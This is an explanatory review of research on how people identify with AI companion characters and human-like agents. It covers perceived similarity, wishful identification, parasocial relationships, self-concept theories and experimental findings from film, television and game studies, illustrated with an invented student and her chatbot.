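# Identification with AI agents: how human-like characters and users' self-concepts shape responses to AI

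## What identification means, and how it differs from liking and attachment

In media research, identification is the experience of taking on a character's perspective, feelings and goals while engaged with that character. Researchers developed the idea to study novels, film and television, and since about 2022 they have applied it to chatbots, virtual influencers (computer-generated personalities with social media accounts) and companion apps, which offer AI characters for friendship, romance or role-play. Some have also begun to test whether talking to a human-like agent changes how people describe themselves. In ordinary speech and a fair amount of published research, "identifying with" a character can mean resembling it, admiring it, feeling what it feels or being fond of it. These are separate responses, and evidence about one may not apply to the others.

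Nadia, an invented student, is in her first term at university and too shy to speak in seminars. Every evening she chats for an hour with Juno, a character on a companion app. Juno's profile describes a law student from a small town, and its messages are quick, funny and very confident. After a few weeks, Nadia tells her sister four things: "She's like me." "I want to be like her." "When she told me how she faced down her landlord, I felt it from her side." "She's my friend."

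"She's like me" expresses perceived similarity, the belief that a character resembles oneself. The resemblance can be in looks, demographics, beliefs, personality or values, according to *Stories in Action*, a review of research on stories. Perceived similarity is a judgment that doesn't require imagination. Nadia could make it, rightly or wrongly, from Juno's profile before reading any messages.

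*Tweens' Wishful Identification and Parasocial Relationships With YouTubers* defines wishful identification as the desire to be like a media personality and distinguishes it from liking, since a person can enjoy a character's company without wanting to be like them. Nadia wants Juno's nerve because she has little of her own, so she cannot also feel similar to Juno on that trait, though she can share Juno's small town and still envy her nerve. Older audience research called both responses identification, labeling them "similarity identification" and "wishful identification", and some questionnaires now given to chatbot users still use these labels. Neither response requires Nadia to take Juno's perspective.

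"She's my friend" describes a parasocial relationship, a lasting, one-sided sense of knowing a media figure as one would know a friend. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined "para-social interaction" in 1956 for the apparent face-to-face contact between television hosts and viewers at home, according to the encyclopedia entry *Attachment to Media Characters*. Later researchers distinguished parasocial interactions from parasocial relationships. *Harvesting easter eggs*, a 2026 study of media fans, uses the first term for a single episode in which the viewer perceives a performer as an intimate conversational partner, and the second for a relationship that outlasts any one viewing. In both cases, Nadia remains herself and feels warmly towards someone else.

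That leaves the landlord.

### Cohen's definition

Most researchers start from a definition by the communication scholar Jonathan Cohen. In *Defining Identification* (2001), Cohen complained that media researchers widely discussed identification but had neither developed the concept carefully nor tested it rigorously on audiences, even though they used it to explain how media affect people, including how violent films might teach violence. He contrasted spectators, who watch events from a distance, with people who identify, who experience the story "from the inside", as if its events were happening to them.

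Cohen's definition, which *"Identifying with a character" but "embodying an avatar"* (Kukshinov and Bowman, 2026) quotes at length, centers on sharing a character's perspective and feeling with the character. He describes a process of "increasing loss of self-awareness", in which a stronger emotional and cognitive connection with the character temporarily replaces attention to oneself. He adds that the audience member is "internalizing a point of view" rather than projecting her own identity onto someone else. So if Nadia imagines how she would have felt in front of that landlord, she is not identifying with Juno, because she has put herself in Juno's situation and remained Nadia. To identify, she has to want what Juno wants and be angry for Juno's reasons.

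Tukachinsky Forster's *Character Engagement and Identification* describes the three parts of identification in Cohen's account: a cognitive part (understanding events as the character does), an emotional part (feeling what the character feels) and a motivational part (adopting the character's goals). Liking and pity don't count as identification, because both are feelings about a character. Even specialists can blur this distinction. *Evoking and Measuring Identification with Narrative Characters* (Van Krieken, Hoeken and Sanders, 2017) introduces identification with an anecdote about the Irish politician Daniel O'Connell, who reportedly threw Dickens's *The Old Curiosity Shop* out of a train window on reading that little Nell had died. The example is doubtful under Cohen's account, because O'Connell was grieving for Nell rather than feeling what she felt.

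Van Krieken and colleagues treat similarity and likeability as possible causes of identification rather than parts of it, so experiments can test the connection. In one experiment they describe, students read about a student who lived either with her parents or in student housing. Readers whose own living arrangements matched hers felt more similar to her, but they did not identify with her more strongly. Living arrangements may be too superficial a similarity to affect identification, since Cohen holds that shared attitudes and personality matter more than shared demographics. Identification may also come first, since Tukachinsky Forster points out that people who already identify with a character may then notice, or exaggerate, what they have in common with it. So when Nadia says that Juno is like her, the similarity she sees could be a cause or a result of her identification.

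Researchers disagree about how much people lose their sense of self when they identify with a character. In Tukachinsky Forster's account, identification in its purest form makes a reader's own self briefly harder to call to mind, although readers move back and forth between being themselves and being the character. Cohen later adopted a milder view. In *Media, Identity, and the Self*, Cohen, Appel and Slater describe the character merging with the audience member's self. They compare this to watching events through a camera strapped to another person, where the view is intimate but viewers still know that they are the ones watching. The milder view fits Nadia better, if only because she has to keep writing her own side of the conversation.

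### A character that answers

It may matter that a user types her own half of a conversation with an AI. In *The Differential Effects of Direct Address on Parasocial Experience and Identification*, Cohen, Oliver and Bilandzic (2019) showed some viewers clips from the political drama *House of Cards* in which the lead character speaks to the camera, and showed others clips without this direct address. They reasoned that direct address should strengthen parasocial experience if that is an imagined interaction, but should not affect identification if that is a merging with the character. The results supported treating the two as separate concepts.

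A chatbot mostly addresses its user. If the finding carries over, an hour with Juno should build a sense of friendship more readily than identification, and identification should occur mainly where Juno narrates, as in the landlord story, or where Nadia joins in a role-play. Tukachinsky Forster reports a series of studies by Geoff Kaufman and Lisa Libby in which self-conscious readers, and readers whose attention was on their own identity, found it harder to identify with a character. A companion that keeps asking about Nadia's day keeps her attention on herself, which is a second reason to expect less identification. Both results come from studies of stories, so for chatbots this remains a prediction.

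In his encyclopedia entry *Identification* (2008), Cohen argues that viewers are more likely to move in and out of identification and parasocial response as they watch than to respond in one fixed way throughout. He is answering the objection that viewers respond to characters as witnesses, from outside. *Explicating para-social interaction*, a survey of 150 undergraduates, found that parasocial interaction had high positive associations with identification, liking, similarity and imitation, especially the first two. People who alternate between responses would produce this pattern, but so would people who cannot distinguish the questions, and a researcher cannot tell which happened from a single questionnaire given after viewing.

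The term "parasocial" also fits chatbots imperfectly, because Horton and Wohl's television host could not hear the viewer, whereas AI agents can "talk back" (*How AI Companionship Develops*, 2025). *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of role-play on the service Character.AI, argues that replies fitted to each message can create an illusion of reciprocity, which may make these interactions more potent than traditional one-way ones. Some users in the study reported missing real-life engagements to spend longer on the site. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers who use companion chatbots, traces the feeling of reciprocity to replies that respond to what the user has just written, continuity between conversations, and the impression that the chatbot is "someone-like". It proposes this as a perspective for research and does not claim that reciprocity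 alone causes attachment or dependence.

The term is still useful because the relationship remains one-sided, though in a different way. Juno's replies depend on every word Nadia types, but Nadia worries about Juno and, as far as anyone knows, Juno does not worry about her.

### Self-concept, anthropomorphism and persona

All four of Nadia's remarks refer to her self-concept, the psychological term for a person's beliefs about their own traits, abilities and roles. Cohen and colleagues stress that these beliefs can differ a good deal from the person's real attributes or from how others see them. Nadia may believe that she is dull while everyone in her seminar thinks she is just quiet. According to the view that Cohen and colleagues describe as current in psychology, the self-concept has fairly stable components, but the situation determines which are active at a given moment. The self-concept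 also includes selves a person does not yet have, such as the ideal self, which is the person one wants to be. Wishful identification involves the ideal self, since a character like Juno can be close to a person's ideal self and far from their actual one. Theories of self-congruence (the felt match between an agent's character and one's actual or ideal self) and of self-AI integration (a proposed process by which a person comes to treat an agent as part of the self-concept) both build on these beliefs about the self.

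None of this could start if Nadia saw Juno only as text on a screen. Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed three psychological conditions to explain why people anthropomorphize at some times and not at others.

One condition is available knowledge. People know far more about being human than about being anything else, and they apply that knowledge when something cues it. Small cues can be enough. *Are You Looking at Me*, an article from the University of Chicago's business school, gives eyes and a voice as examples. Juno has a name, a portrait and a sense of humour. Another condition is the need to explain and predict what an agent will do, which Epley and colleagues call effectance motivation. If Juno turns curt one evening, Nadia can act on the explanation "she's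 annoyed with me" but not on a guess about a software update. The last condition is a desire for social contact, and Nadia has just moved to a city where she knows nobody.

Recent findings on chatbots fit the theory. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, cite research in which loneliness correlated with anthropomorphism, emotional connection and trust towards chatbots, and other work in which people more prone to anthropomorphism felt more social connection after talking to one. The correlations with loneliness do not establish causation. Fabes and colleagues also cite Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass's experiments from the 1990s, in which people returned a computer's politeness even when they explicitly denied that computers warranted social treatment. People can therefore treat an agent socially without believing that it has a mind.

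This matters for identification because Nadia is responding to both a character and the software that produces it. Readers share Hermione Granger's fears without believing that the book itself is afraid. Nadia can likewise feel Juno's anger at the landlord as she would a fictional person's, without attributing any feelings to the language model. Or she can believe that something in the app was really angry. If a questionnaire only measures whether people think an agent "has feelings", researchers may not be able to distinguish these two responses.

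Developers, companion app companies and users all shape a chatbot's character, or persona. A chatbot runs on a language model, software that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce plausible continuations and can therefore write in almost any voice. The model's developer trains it further, typically on sample replies and on ratings of its own replies, until it has a default manner. The company behind a companion app then adds written instructions that give the character a name, a history and a way of talking. *Mikasa* (2026) describes a companion character inspired by Japanese fan culture, including its prompt design principles and a memory that stores the character's attributes, the user's preferences and the state of the relationship. Participants in *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) could set a chatbot's personality with sliders. Several likened it to a close friend, and seeing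 it as a partner encouraged them to keep adjusting its traits towards their ideal companion.

Such a persona does not fit neatly into existing categories in media research. Kukshinov and Bowman separate a game's characters, whose motives and feelings the designers fix in advance, from avatars, which players control and customise and which represent the players themselves. They argue that people identify with characters but embody avatars, and that controlling a figure has nothing to do with identifying with it. They would say a player can identify with Lara Croft, the heroine of *Tomb Raider*, by sharing her values, however different the player looks. Juno is adjustable, like an avatar, but it does not represent Nadia, and it comes with opinions, a history and a quarrel with a landlord, like a character. Juno is therefore closer to a character, though one that changes under the user's influence.

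That influence makes the remark "She's like me" harder to interpret. Fabes and colleagues note that a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so the chatbot a person talks to at the five-hundredth interaction is meaningfully different from the one they talked to at the tenth. If Juno has picked up Nadia's jokes and complaints, Nadia partly created the likeness she sees. A survey that finds similarity and attachment rising together among long-term users cannot show whether the likeness drew them in or long use produced both. To find out, researchers have to assign the degree of likeness themselves before the first message.

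Studies of AI agents need to address two questions. The first is whether identification changes how people respond to an agent, such as whether they trust it, confide in it, take its advice or come back the next evening. Work on fiction gives some reason to expect so, but the answer may depend on which of Nadia's four remarks matches what a study measured. The second is whether identification changes the person. Cohen and colleagues distinguish media effects that briefly bring certain thoughts about oneself to mind from effects that last. Nadia might call herself confident on a questionnaire ten minutes after saying goodnight to Juno, but that wouldn't show whether she will put her hand up in the seminar in March, which is much harder to study.

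## Theories of how an AI agent becomes part of a person's self-concept

In Cohen's account, identification requires the audience to adopt a character's viewpoint. Almost every scene of a film gives them one, because the hero wants something, meets an obstacle and reacts. A chatbot mostly addresses the user as "you". When Juno asks Nadia about her seminar, Nadia is the only one in the conversation with a problem and a plan, so she has no other viewpoint to adopt.

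*Sensing the Media Character* (Razpurker-Apfeld and Tal-Or, 2023) adds to the *House of Cards* finding with a newer experiment, which randomly assigned 116 people to watch one of three film clips that differed in how the protagonist addressed others. Looking straight at the audience increased parasocial interaction but not identification, while looking at a partner increased identification but not parasocial interaction. Viewers in the direct-gaze group also rated their own surroundings as noisier, warmer and more crowded, as they might if another person were in the room.

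Juno nearly always addresses Nadia directly. An actor's gaze differs from a line of text, but the result for the partner fits the expectation that Nadia will identify with Juno mainly in stories and role-play.

### Another person, a character or a copy

An agent can be a separate character the user talks to, a character the user directs, or a copy of the user, and identifying with it means something different in each case.

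The app presents Juno as another person. Perceived similarity, wishful identification and parasocial relationships all fit this, because in each, Nadia resembles, envies or is fond of somebody else. Klimmt, Hefner and Vorderer (2009), in *The video game experience as 'true' identification*, call such relationships "dyadic". They argue that video games also allow "monadic" identification, in which players adopt properties they value in the character and temporarily see themselves differently.

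Two years earlier, Hefner, Klimmt and Vorderer had explained the mechanism in *Identification with the Player Character as Determinant of Video Game Enjoyment*, starting from the view that the self-concept shifts with the situation. For example, a man who thinks he is less brave than he would like to be counts James Bond's courage as his own while playing him. This narrows the gap between the person he believes he is and the person he wants to be, which feels good and is part of why he enjoys the game. He enjoys this only if the role appeals to him and he plays reasonably well. Unlike in Cohen's account, where people pay less attention to themselves during identification, the player remains aware of himself but sees himself differently.

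With chatbots, this theory applies to users who write the character's lines. Suppose Nadia stops chatting with Juno and plays her instead. She types what Juno says to the landlord, and the app writes the landlord's replies. Nadia is now like the man playing Bond, and if the theory is right, she will feel bolder for as long as the scene lasts.

The early evidence for merging was thin. Hefner and colleagues ran a pilot in which 30 male students either played the war game *Battlefield 2* for six minutes or watched a recording of it. On a five-point scale, the players scored 2.72 for identification and the watchers 2.1. Among the 15 players, those who described themselves as more "masculine" and more "powerful" also reported more identification. But the men described themselves only once, after playing, so those who already felt powerful may have found it easier to identify with a soldier. The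 identification questionnaire also included the item "I have forgotten myself during the game", which is closer to Cohen's idea than to merging. A later experiment, *Cognitive Processes Involved in Video Game Identification*, compared players' self-descriptions with those of a control group. In its sample of 60 men, those who played the shooter *Call of Duty 2* described themselves as less gentle and more soldier-like.

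Kukshinov and Bowman hold that control has nothing to do with identification, and they list the Hefner paper among those that confuse characters with avatars. They also cite a study by Hofer and colleagues in which players felt less like they were the figure on screen when it expressed more emotion, because the emotion reminded them that it was someone else. For the same reason, a chatbot persona with a strong temperament of its own should be hard to merge with. This is less of a problem for users who write the character's lines, since they supply the emotions themselves.

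An app could also fit Juno to Nadia's old messages until it wrote as she does. Partial copies already exist. *People Affiliate more with AI that Resemble to Themselves* recounts how researchers have prompted models to write in an anxious or an extroverted style, which matches some users and not others. Identification in Cohen's sense explains little here, because the copy's viewpoint is already Nadia's, and wishful identification doesn't apply, because she is already like the copy. Perceived similarity still applies, but Nadia may not accept the copy as a likeness. Unlike an avatar, which its player controls, a copy produces its own lines, including some she would never have written. It therefore works partly like another person's opinion of her. If it apologises in every message, she may laugh, or she may be hurt to think that she sounds like that.

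### From a human-like agent to a changed self-concept

None of these accounts explains how an agent could become a lasting part of the way a person thinks about herself. Alabed, Javornik and Gregory-Smith (2022), in *AI anthropomorphism and its effect on users’ self-congruence and self–AI integration*, proposed a sequence that begins with the agent's design. They distinguish levels of anthropomorphism by how closely agents mimic human behaviour. Anthropomorphism affects self-congruence (the felt match with the user's self), which in turn can lead to self-AI integration, a concept they introduced.

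Nadia might compare herself with an AI character like Juno, which she could hardly do with a search box. Juno might resemble her as she is, because they share a small-town background, or as she hopes to become, because Juno has the nerve she wants. After some months, Nadia might no longer think of Juno as a thing she uses. She might describe herself as someone who talks things through with Juno, just as she would say that she plays the cello or is the eldest child.

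Alabed and colleagues list several conditions that may alter this sequence, including consumer traits, situational factors, social exclusion and self-construal, the degree to which people define themselves as separate individuals or through their relationships. For example, someone who defines herself through her friends and has just been left out by them could plausibly take an agent into her self-concept faster than someone with a full social life. The predicted consequences for individuals, groups and societies are mixed, and include emotional connection and "digital dementia", a popular name for the loss of memory and other mental skills through reliance on devices.

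All of this was conceptual when the paper appeared. The paper drew the two links from research in psychology, marketing and human–computer interaction and set out an agenda for testing them. Both links are open to doubt.

Making an agent more human-like may not make it a closer match to the user's self. *Human-AI attachment* (2026), also a theoretical paper, points out that as agents become more human-like, people may take the human form as a sign of an independent identity rather than see the agent as an extension of themselves. It also cites research in which people who had helped to create a robot did see it as an extension of themselves. So helping to make an agent may matter more than how human the agent seems. If Nadia had chosen Juno's traits herself, she might feel that Juno was partly hers even if it wrote like a machine.

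The framework's own follow-up study complicated the step from congruence to integration. In *More than just a chat*, Alabed, Javornik and colleagues interviewed 20 regular users of agents such as Siri, Google Assistant and Replika, a companion app, and sorted their relationships into four types by self-congruence and self-AI integration. Both were prominent in what they call replacement and committed relationships, where people relied on the agent for companionship, personal growth or help overcoming past traumas. People in aspiring relationships wanted companionship to relieve loneliness or exclusion, but felt that the agents' technical limits prevented it.

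Functional relationships don't fit this sequence well. These users saw the agent as an important part of how they performed at work, yet they felt little match with it and kept themselves separate from it, partly for fear of losing their uniqueness and autonomy. An agent can apparently become part of a person's professional self-concept without resembling her. Twenty interviews can show that such people exist, but not how common they are or whether the match or the integration came first, and the authors call for studies that follow users over time.

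In *How Human Personality Will Change With the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Mayer (2025) argues that using AI may change people's motives and emotional responses as well as their self-concept. He distinguishes people who use AI as a coach from those who use it for company, and urges psychologists to classify types of interaction and relate them to measures of personality. His account is also theoretical and draws its evidence partly from the effects of earlier technologies.

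### Self-expansion and self-verification

Older theories about the self give more definite predictions, though they were not written about chatbots. Arthur and Elaine Aron proposed the self-expansion model of close relationships in 1986, and *Self-expansion motivation and inclusion of others in self* (Aron, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2022) reviews the work that followed. The model's two principles are that people want to expand what they are capable of, and that one way they do so is through close relationships, in which they come to experience a partner's resources, perspectives and identities as partly their own. For example, a woman who marries a sailor may start to think of herself as someone who knows about the sea.

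On this theory, an agent with qualities the user lacks can add much more to her self-concept than one very like her. Suppose Juno helps Nadia write a firm letter to her landlord, and the landlord backs down. Nadia may come to believe that she is a person who can write such letters. She only has to count Juno's abilities among the things she can draw on, without confusing herself with Juno, and a chatbot that is available at any hour makes that easy. Whether the theory also requires a kind of closeness that people reach only with other people is an open question. The answer matters for applying the theory to an agent whose side of the friendship is a persona.

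Self-verification theory, which William Swann developed in the 1980s, holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, an idea Swann credits Prescott Lecky with advancing in 1945. This holds even for people who think badly of themselves. *The Saboteur Within* (Ashokkumar and Swann, 2020) explains that a stable self-view lets people predict how others will treat them and know how to behave in return, and that an unexpected compliment puts this in doubt.

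In one experiment that Ashokkumar and Swann describe, people thought aloud while choosing between an evaluator who had judged them favourably and one who had judged them unfavourably. Those with negative self-views at first liked the favourable evaluator, then grew suspicious and tended to choose the other, who seemed to know them better. When experimenters rushed the choice, or had people rehearse a phone number while choosing, even those with negative self-views picked the favourable evaluator. People react to praise immediately but need time and attention to check it against their self-view.

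People may enjoy praise at first and doubt it later, so a rating of how close a person feels to a chatbot, taken right after a short conversation, may capture the pleasure and miss the doubt. The doubt shows in marriage, where people with negative self-views were less committed to spouses who thought well of them, whereas in dating couples even people with negative self-views preferred partners who admired them. Ashokkumar and Swann suggest that the wish to be seen accurately takes over once people feel sure that their partner is "hooked". Under this theory, users of a companion app might reach that point quickly because the app never threatens to leave, or they might keep preferring admiration, as dating people do, because they can easily leave too.

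Self-verification also fits poorly with the idea of a similar agent, because it depends on what Juno conveys about Nadia, not on Juno's own personality. A shy Juno could still tell Nadia that she is brilliant, and a bold one could agree that she is shy. Only when the agent is a copy of the user does its personality also convey a judgment about the user's.

### Self-discrepancy and the threat to human distinctiveness

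In *Self-Discrepancy*, Higgins (1987) distinguishes the actual self, the ideal self, and the ought self, which is the person someone thinks they should be. Each can be seen from the person's own standpoint or from that of someone important to them, such as a parent, whose hopes for them may differ from their own. People who fall short of an ideal tend to feel dejected, while those who fall short of a duty tend to feel agitated.

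*Self-Discrepancies and Emotional Vulnerability* reports an experiment in which discussing hopes or duties was enough to stir these feelings. The researchers selected people with large gaps of both kinds and people with small ones. Half of each group discussed their own and their parents' hopes for them, and the other half discussed duties and obligations. Talking about hopes made people with large gaps more dejected, and talking about duties made them more agitated. People with small gaps did not react this way.

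If talking about an ideal can have this effect, an hour with someone who embodies it might too. Every evening, Juno displays the nerve that Nadia wants. Yet Hefner and colleagues used the same theory to explain why playing James Bond is fun. The theory predicts both effects, depending on whether the user plays the character or talks with it. When Nadia plays Juno, she takes on that nerve and the gap between her and her ideal narrows, but when she listens to Juno, she may compare herself and notice the gap more. A persona that is mainly a conversation partner should therefore produce the unpleasant effect more often than the pleasant one, chiefly in users who already feel far from their ideals.

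The remaining theory concerns people's sense of themselves as human. In *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (2016), Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten argued that robots which resemble people too closely threaten human distinctiveness, the sense that humans as a group differ from machines. They drew on research showing that people like their own groups to be clearly different from others, and often respond to unwelcome similarity by stressing the differences. As an example, they cite Frédéric Kaplan's remark that once machines could play chess, people stopped thinking of it as a typically human skill.

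They tested the idea with photographs. In their main study, 182 people each saw one kind of robot: mechanical machines, humanoids with a roughly human body, or androids modelled closely on real people. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements such as "The robot seems to lessen the value of human existence". Androids averaged 3.23, humanoids 2.62 and mechanical robots 2.19, so even the average for androids was on the disagreeing side of the scale. In a further study, 51 students, nearly all of them women, rated all three kinds and again judged androids the most damaging. The students also thought androids blurred the line between people and machines the most, and this statistically accounted for the damage they expected.

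This finding is hard to extend to chatbots. In the main study, the robots' human-like appearance explained the difference in perceived damage, and the amount of feeling people attributed to them did not. A text chatbot has no body to look human. But people attributed hardly any feeling to the photographed robots (2.39 out of 7 for androids), so the study was a weak test of whether an apparent mind matters. An agent that jokes and sympathises for an hour would be a stronger one. The threat in the study was also to humans as a group, whereas the functional users in Alabed and colleagues' interviews feared for their own uniqueness, so Nadia might not mind machines that seem human but still dislike one that seems like her.

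### Where the predictions conflict

The table lists each theory's implications for an agent that resembles the user as she is and for one that resembles the person she wants to be. Most of the entries are extrapolations.

| Theory | Agent similar to the user | Agent like the user's ideal self | Basis for applying it to chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-AI integration | Integration through a match with the actual self | Integration through a match with the ideal self | Conceptual framework, then 20 interviews |
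| Merging with a character | Little change, since there is little to adopt | The user feels closer to her ideal while playing the character | Experiments with video games |
| Self-expansion | Little growth | The user counts the agent's strengths as partly her own | Research on close human relationships |
| Self-verification | Comfort, if the likeness confirms her self-view | Early pleasure in its praise, then doubt if she thinks badly of herself | Research on feedback between people |
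| Self-discrepancy | Little change, unless the likeness recalls a trait she dislikes | Dejection if she compares herself with it | Experiments that reminded people of their ideals |
| Distinctiveness threat | Unease, and more stress on what sets her apart | Unease if it seems too human | Ratings of robot photographs |

The theories disagree most about an agent that resembles the user's ideal self. Self-expansion theory predicts that Nadia gains from Juno's confidence, while self-discrepancy theory predicts that it lowers her mood. Both could be right if she feels better about herself when Juno's help works and worse when she only watches Juno being clever. A study that averages over a whole conversation would then find little overall effect, even if both effects were strong.

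An agent that resembles its user can provide comfort through self-verification and cause unease by threatening the user's distinctiveness. Which response is stronger may depend on what they share. An agent that shares Nadia's shyness confirms something she believes about herself, whereas one that shares her exact turns of phrase takes away something she thought was hers alone. Experimenters who match an agent to users on a single broad trait, such as extroversion, are more likely to produce comfort than unease, so they could easily conclude that similarity is always welcome.

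The theories may predict the same change for different reasons. Suppose Nadia describes herself as more confident after an hour with Juno. She may have merged with the character, added Juno's strengths to her own (self-expansion), or merely picked up Juno's way of talking, as people in conversation tend to do. Timing would help separate these explanations. A change that came from playing a role should fade soon after the role-play stops, but self-expansion should last about as long as the relationship does. Self-expansion should also show up in what she attempts, such as writing a letter she would not have dared to write before.

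## What studies of film, television and game characters found

Nearly all the evidence behind these theories comes from characters that could not reply. Chatbot researchers have borrowed the questionnaires used with viewers, readers and players, and the common assumption that people identify most with characters who resemble them. That assumption holds up well when people rate their own similarity to a character, but much less well when researchers decide how similar they are.

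Much of the later work builds on *Young Adults' Wishful Identification With Television Characters* (2005), a survey by Cynthia Hoffner and Martha Buchanan. They asked 208 young adults how much they wanted to be like a favourite fictional television character, how similar they felt to the character, and how smart, successful, attractive, funny, violent and admired the character seemed. Both men and women reported stronger wishful identification with characters of their own gender and with characters whose attitudes seemed close to their own. Men wanted to be like male characters they saw as successful, intelligent and violent, while women wanted to be like female characters they saw as successful, intelligent, attractive and admired. Whether a character seemed funny made no difference for either group.

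The resemblance was in attitudes, but people mostly admired success and intelligence. If the survey is a guide, Juno's jokes would do little to make Nadia want to be like her, and a successful legal career would do more.

The survey measured neither perspective-taking nor shared feeling, so it cannot show what produces identification in Cohen's sense. It also asked only about favourite characters, whom respondents already liked, and people tend to assume that those they like have good qualities and share their opinions. To find out whether similarity has an effect by itself, researchers have to control how similar the character is to the participant.

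### Assigning similarity instead of asking about it

Researchers can test whether similarity to a character increases identification by writing two versions of a story that differ in the protagonist's age or sex and giving each reader one at random. *Does Character Similarity Increase Identification and Persuasion?* (Cohen, Weimann-Saks and Mazor-Tregerman, 2018) reports two such experiments, using traits chosen to give similarity a good chance of having an effect. One varied sex and nationality, which the researchers had checked were important to participants' sense of identity, and the other varied age and city of residence, which were central to the story. Sharing these traits with the protagonist did not increase identification or persuasion in either experiment, and sharing sex and nationality did not even make participants feel more similar to the character.

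Defenders of the assumption can reply that if the matched readers didn't feel any more similar, the experiment never tested whether feeling similar leads to identification. *Hey, that could be me* (Ooms, Hoeks and Jansen, 2019) avoided this problem with at least some readers, who did feel more similar to a narrator matched to them. Its participants, 324 students and 258 adults over 40, read a first-person story of about 500 words by someone with advanced cancer. The narrator was 22 or 50 years old, and was either a woman with breast cancer or a man with testicular cancer.

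The students felt more similar to a narrator of their own age, rating the similarity at 4.16 out of 7, against 3.05 for the older narrator. They also identified more with the younger narrator, at 4.91 against 4.48. The difference was about one standard deviation for similarity but less than half a standard deviation for identification.

The older adults felt about equally similar to both narrators (2.98 for the 50-year-old and 3.02 for the 22-year-old), yet identified more with the 22-year-old (4.55 versus 4.04). Ooms and colleagues suggest that some had children of that age, that cancer in the young seems especially unjust, or that people over 40 tend to think of themselves as younger than they are. The first two explanations seem to describe pity more than identification, and the questionnaire may have measured some of both. The older adults' preference was about as strong as the students',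 and perceived similarity does not explain it.

A match in gender had no reliable effect on identification in either group. The women in the stories always had breast cancer and the men always had testicular cancer, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the narrator's gender from that of the illness.

Nearly identical experiments on this question have produced different results. Ooms and colleagues describe two experiments by Chen and colleagues in which students read about a protagonist who either matched them in age and gender or differed in both. Matching had positive effects when the story was about a caffeine overdose, but none in the second experiment, a year later, when the story was about type 2 diabetes.

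*The effect of audience–character similarity on identification with narrative characters* (Huang, Fung and Sun, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pooled 50 results from 39 studies with 11,077 participants. Similarity increased identification by 0.19 of a standard deviation, with a plausible range of 0.10 to 0.28. This is a small effect. If one person were picked at random from those who met a similar character and another from those who met a dissimilar one, the first would have identified more strongly about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

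An effect this small also explains the disagreements between studies. An experiment that shows each person one character needs almost 900 participants to detect it reliably, and the pooled studies averaged fewer than 300. Many studies of that size would miss the effect, and those that detected it would tend to overestimate it. The null results of Cohen, Weimann-Saks and Mazor-Tregerman are therefore compatible with a small but real influence of similarity, though not with the strong influence that designers of "relatable" characters tend to assume.

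Characters who resembled readers psychologically produced larger effects than characters who shared objective characteristics such as age or sex, but the evidence is limited. When Huang and colleagues removed three unusually influential results, the effects were 0.28 for psychological similarity and 0.11 for objective similarity, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only nine of the remaining results concerned psychological similarity, while 36 concerned objective similarity. *Beyond Perceived Similarity*, which introduces a questionnaire on how people recognise themselves in characters, also argues that researchers have concentrated on visible attributes such as gender and race and overlooked personality, attitudes and experience. This gap matters for text chatbots because they have no visible body and can most easily resemble users psychologically.

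Huang and colleagues also found larger effects in studies where each person saw both a similar and a dissimilar character than in studies where each person saw only one. Similarity may be easier to notice by comparison, or participants who see both may guess what the researchers are testing. Someone who scrolls through hundreds of characters on a companion app before choosing one is also comparing, so the larger effect could apply to choosing an agent and the smaller one to talking to it afterwards.

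### Whose side of the story

Telling a story from a character's point of view is a more dependable way to produce identification. De Graaf, Hoeken and colleagues (2012), in *Identification as a mechanism of narrative persuasion*, gave 120 people a story about two characters with opposing goals and varied only whose perspective it took. Perspective influenced whom readers identified with, and their attitudes moved in line with the story.

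Hoeken, Kolthoff and Sanders (2016), in *Story Perspective and Character Similarity as Drivers of Identification of Narrative Persuasion*, compared the effects of perspective and similarity. In one study, 120 people, half of them law students, read about a lawyer in conflict with another character, as told by one or the other. In the second study, the professional was a general practitioner, and 60 of the 120 readers were medical students. Both the perspective and the reader's field of study influenced identification. According to a later paper by one of the three researchers, perspective had the stronger influence, and readers sided with the narrator even when the narrator's opponent was more like them. But when readers felt highly similar to the professional's opponent, perspective no longer changed their attitudes through identification.

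That later paper shows how much the strength of the technique matters. Van Krieken and Sanders (2017), in *Engaging Doctors and Depressed Patients*, wrote two versions of a story about a depressed man's visit to his doctor, changing only how the narrator referred to the two people. One version called the doctor "she" and the man "the patient", which puts the reader nearer the doctor, and the other did the reverse. The readers were 117 Dutch students, about half from medicine and half from the arts.

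The pronouns raised emotional identification with the doctor from 3.11 to 3.75 on a seven-point scale. Being a medical student had a larger effect, raising it from 2.88 to 3.92, so similarity mattered more than viewpoint here. Neither affected identification with the patient, and readers sympathised more with the patient than with the doctor in any case.

The gap between medical and arts students is about four times the average effect in the meta-analysis, but similarity may not fully explain it. Students were not randomly assigned to study medicine, and those who chose it presumably find doctors interesting and admirable. That could make them identify with a doctor, as could their shared training. Van Krieken and Sanders did not ask their readers how similar they felt to the characters. They also concede that the arts students may have felt no kinship with the patient, whom the story introduced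 as a communications specialist because they assumed many arts students aim for such jobs.

So Juno's first-person story about her landlord probably does more to make Nadia identify with her than the small-town childhood they share. A profile listing Juno's age and home town would have only a weak effect by itself.

### Seeing likeness in characters people already like

Yet people who feel similar to a character consistently report identifying with it. In Ooms and colleagues' data, felt similarity predicted identification among both students and older adults, although matching the narrator's age worked as intended only for the students.

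An Israeli study, *Mediated relationships with TV characters* (Cohen and Hershman-Shitrit, 2017), offers the clearest evidence on why measured and perceived similarity behave so differently. Five television actors filled in a standard personality questionnaire as the characters they played in comedies. Viewers filled it in twice, once for themselves and once as they thought the character would. Measured similarity was how closely a viewer's answers about themselves matched the actor's answers, and perceived similarity was how closely the viewer's own two sets of answers matched.

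Viewers' perceived similarity to the character was mostly unrelated to their actual similarity, as judged by the actor who played the character. Only perceived similarity was associated with identification and with the strength of the parasocial relationship.

Viewers scored high on perceived similarity if they described the character much as they had just described themselves, even if they never said the character was like them. Affection for a character could therefore raise the score. For example, a shy viewer who adores a loud, rude character may decide that the rudeness hides a nervous, considerate person, and answer the questionnaire accordingly.

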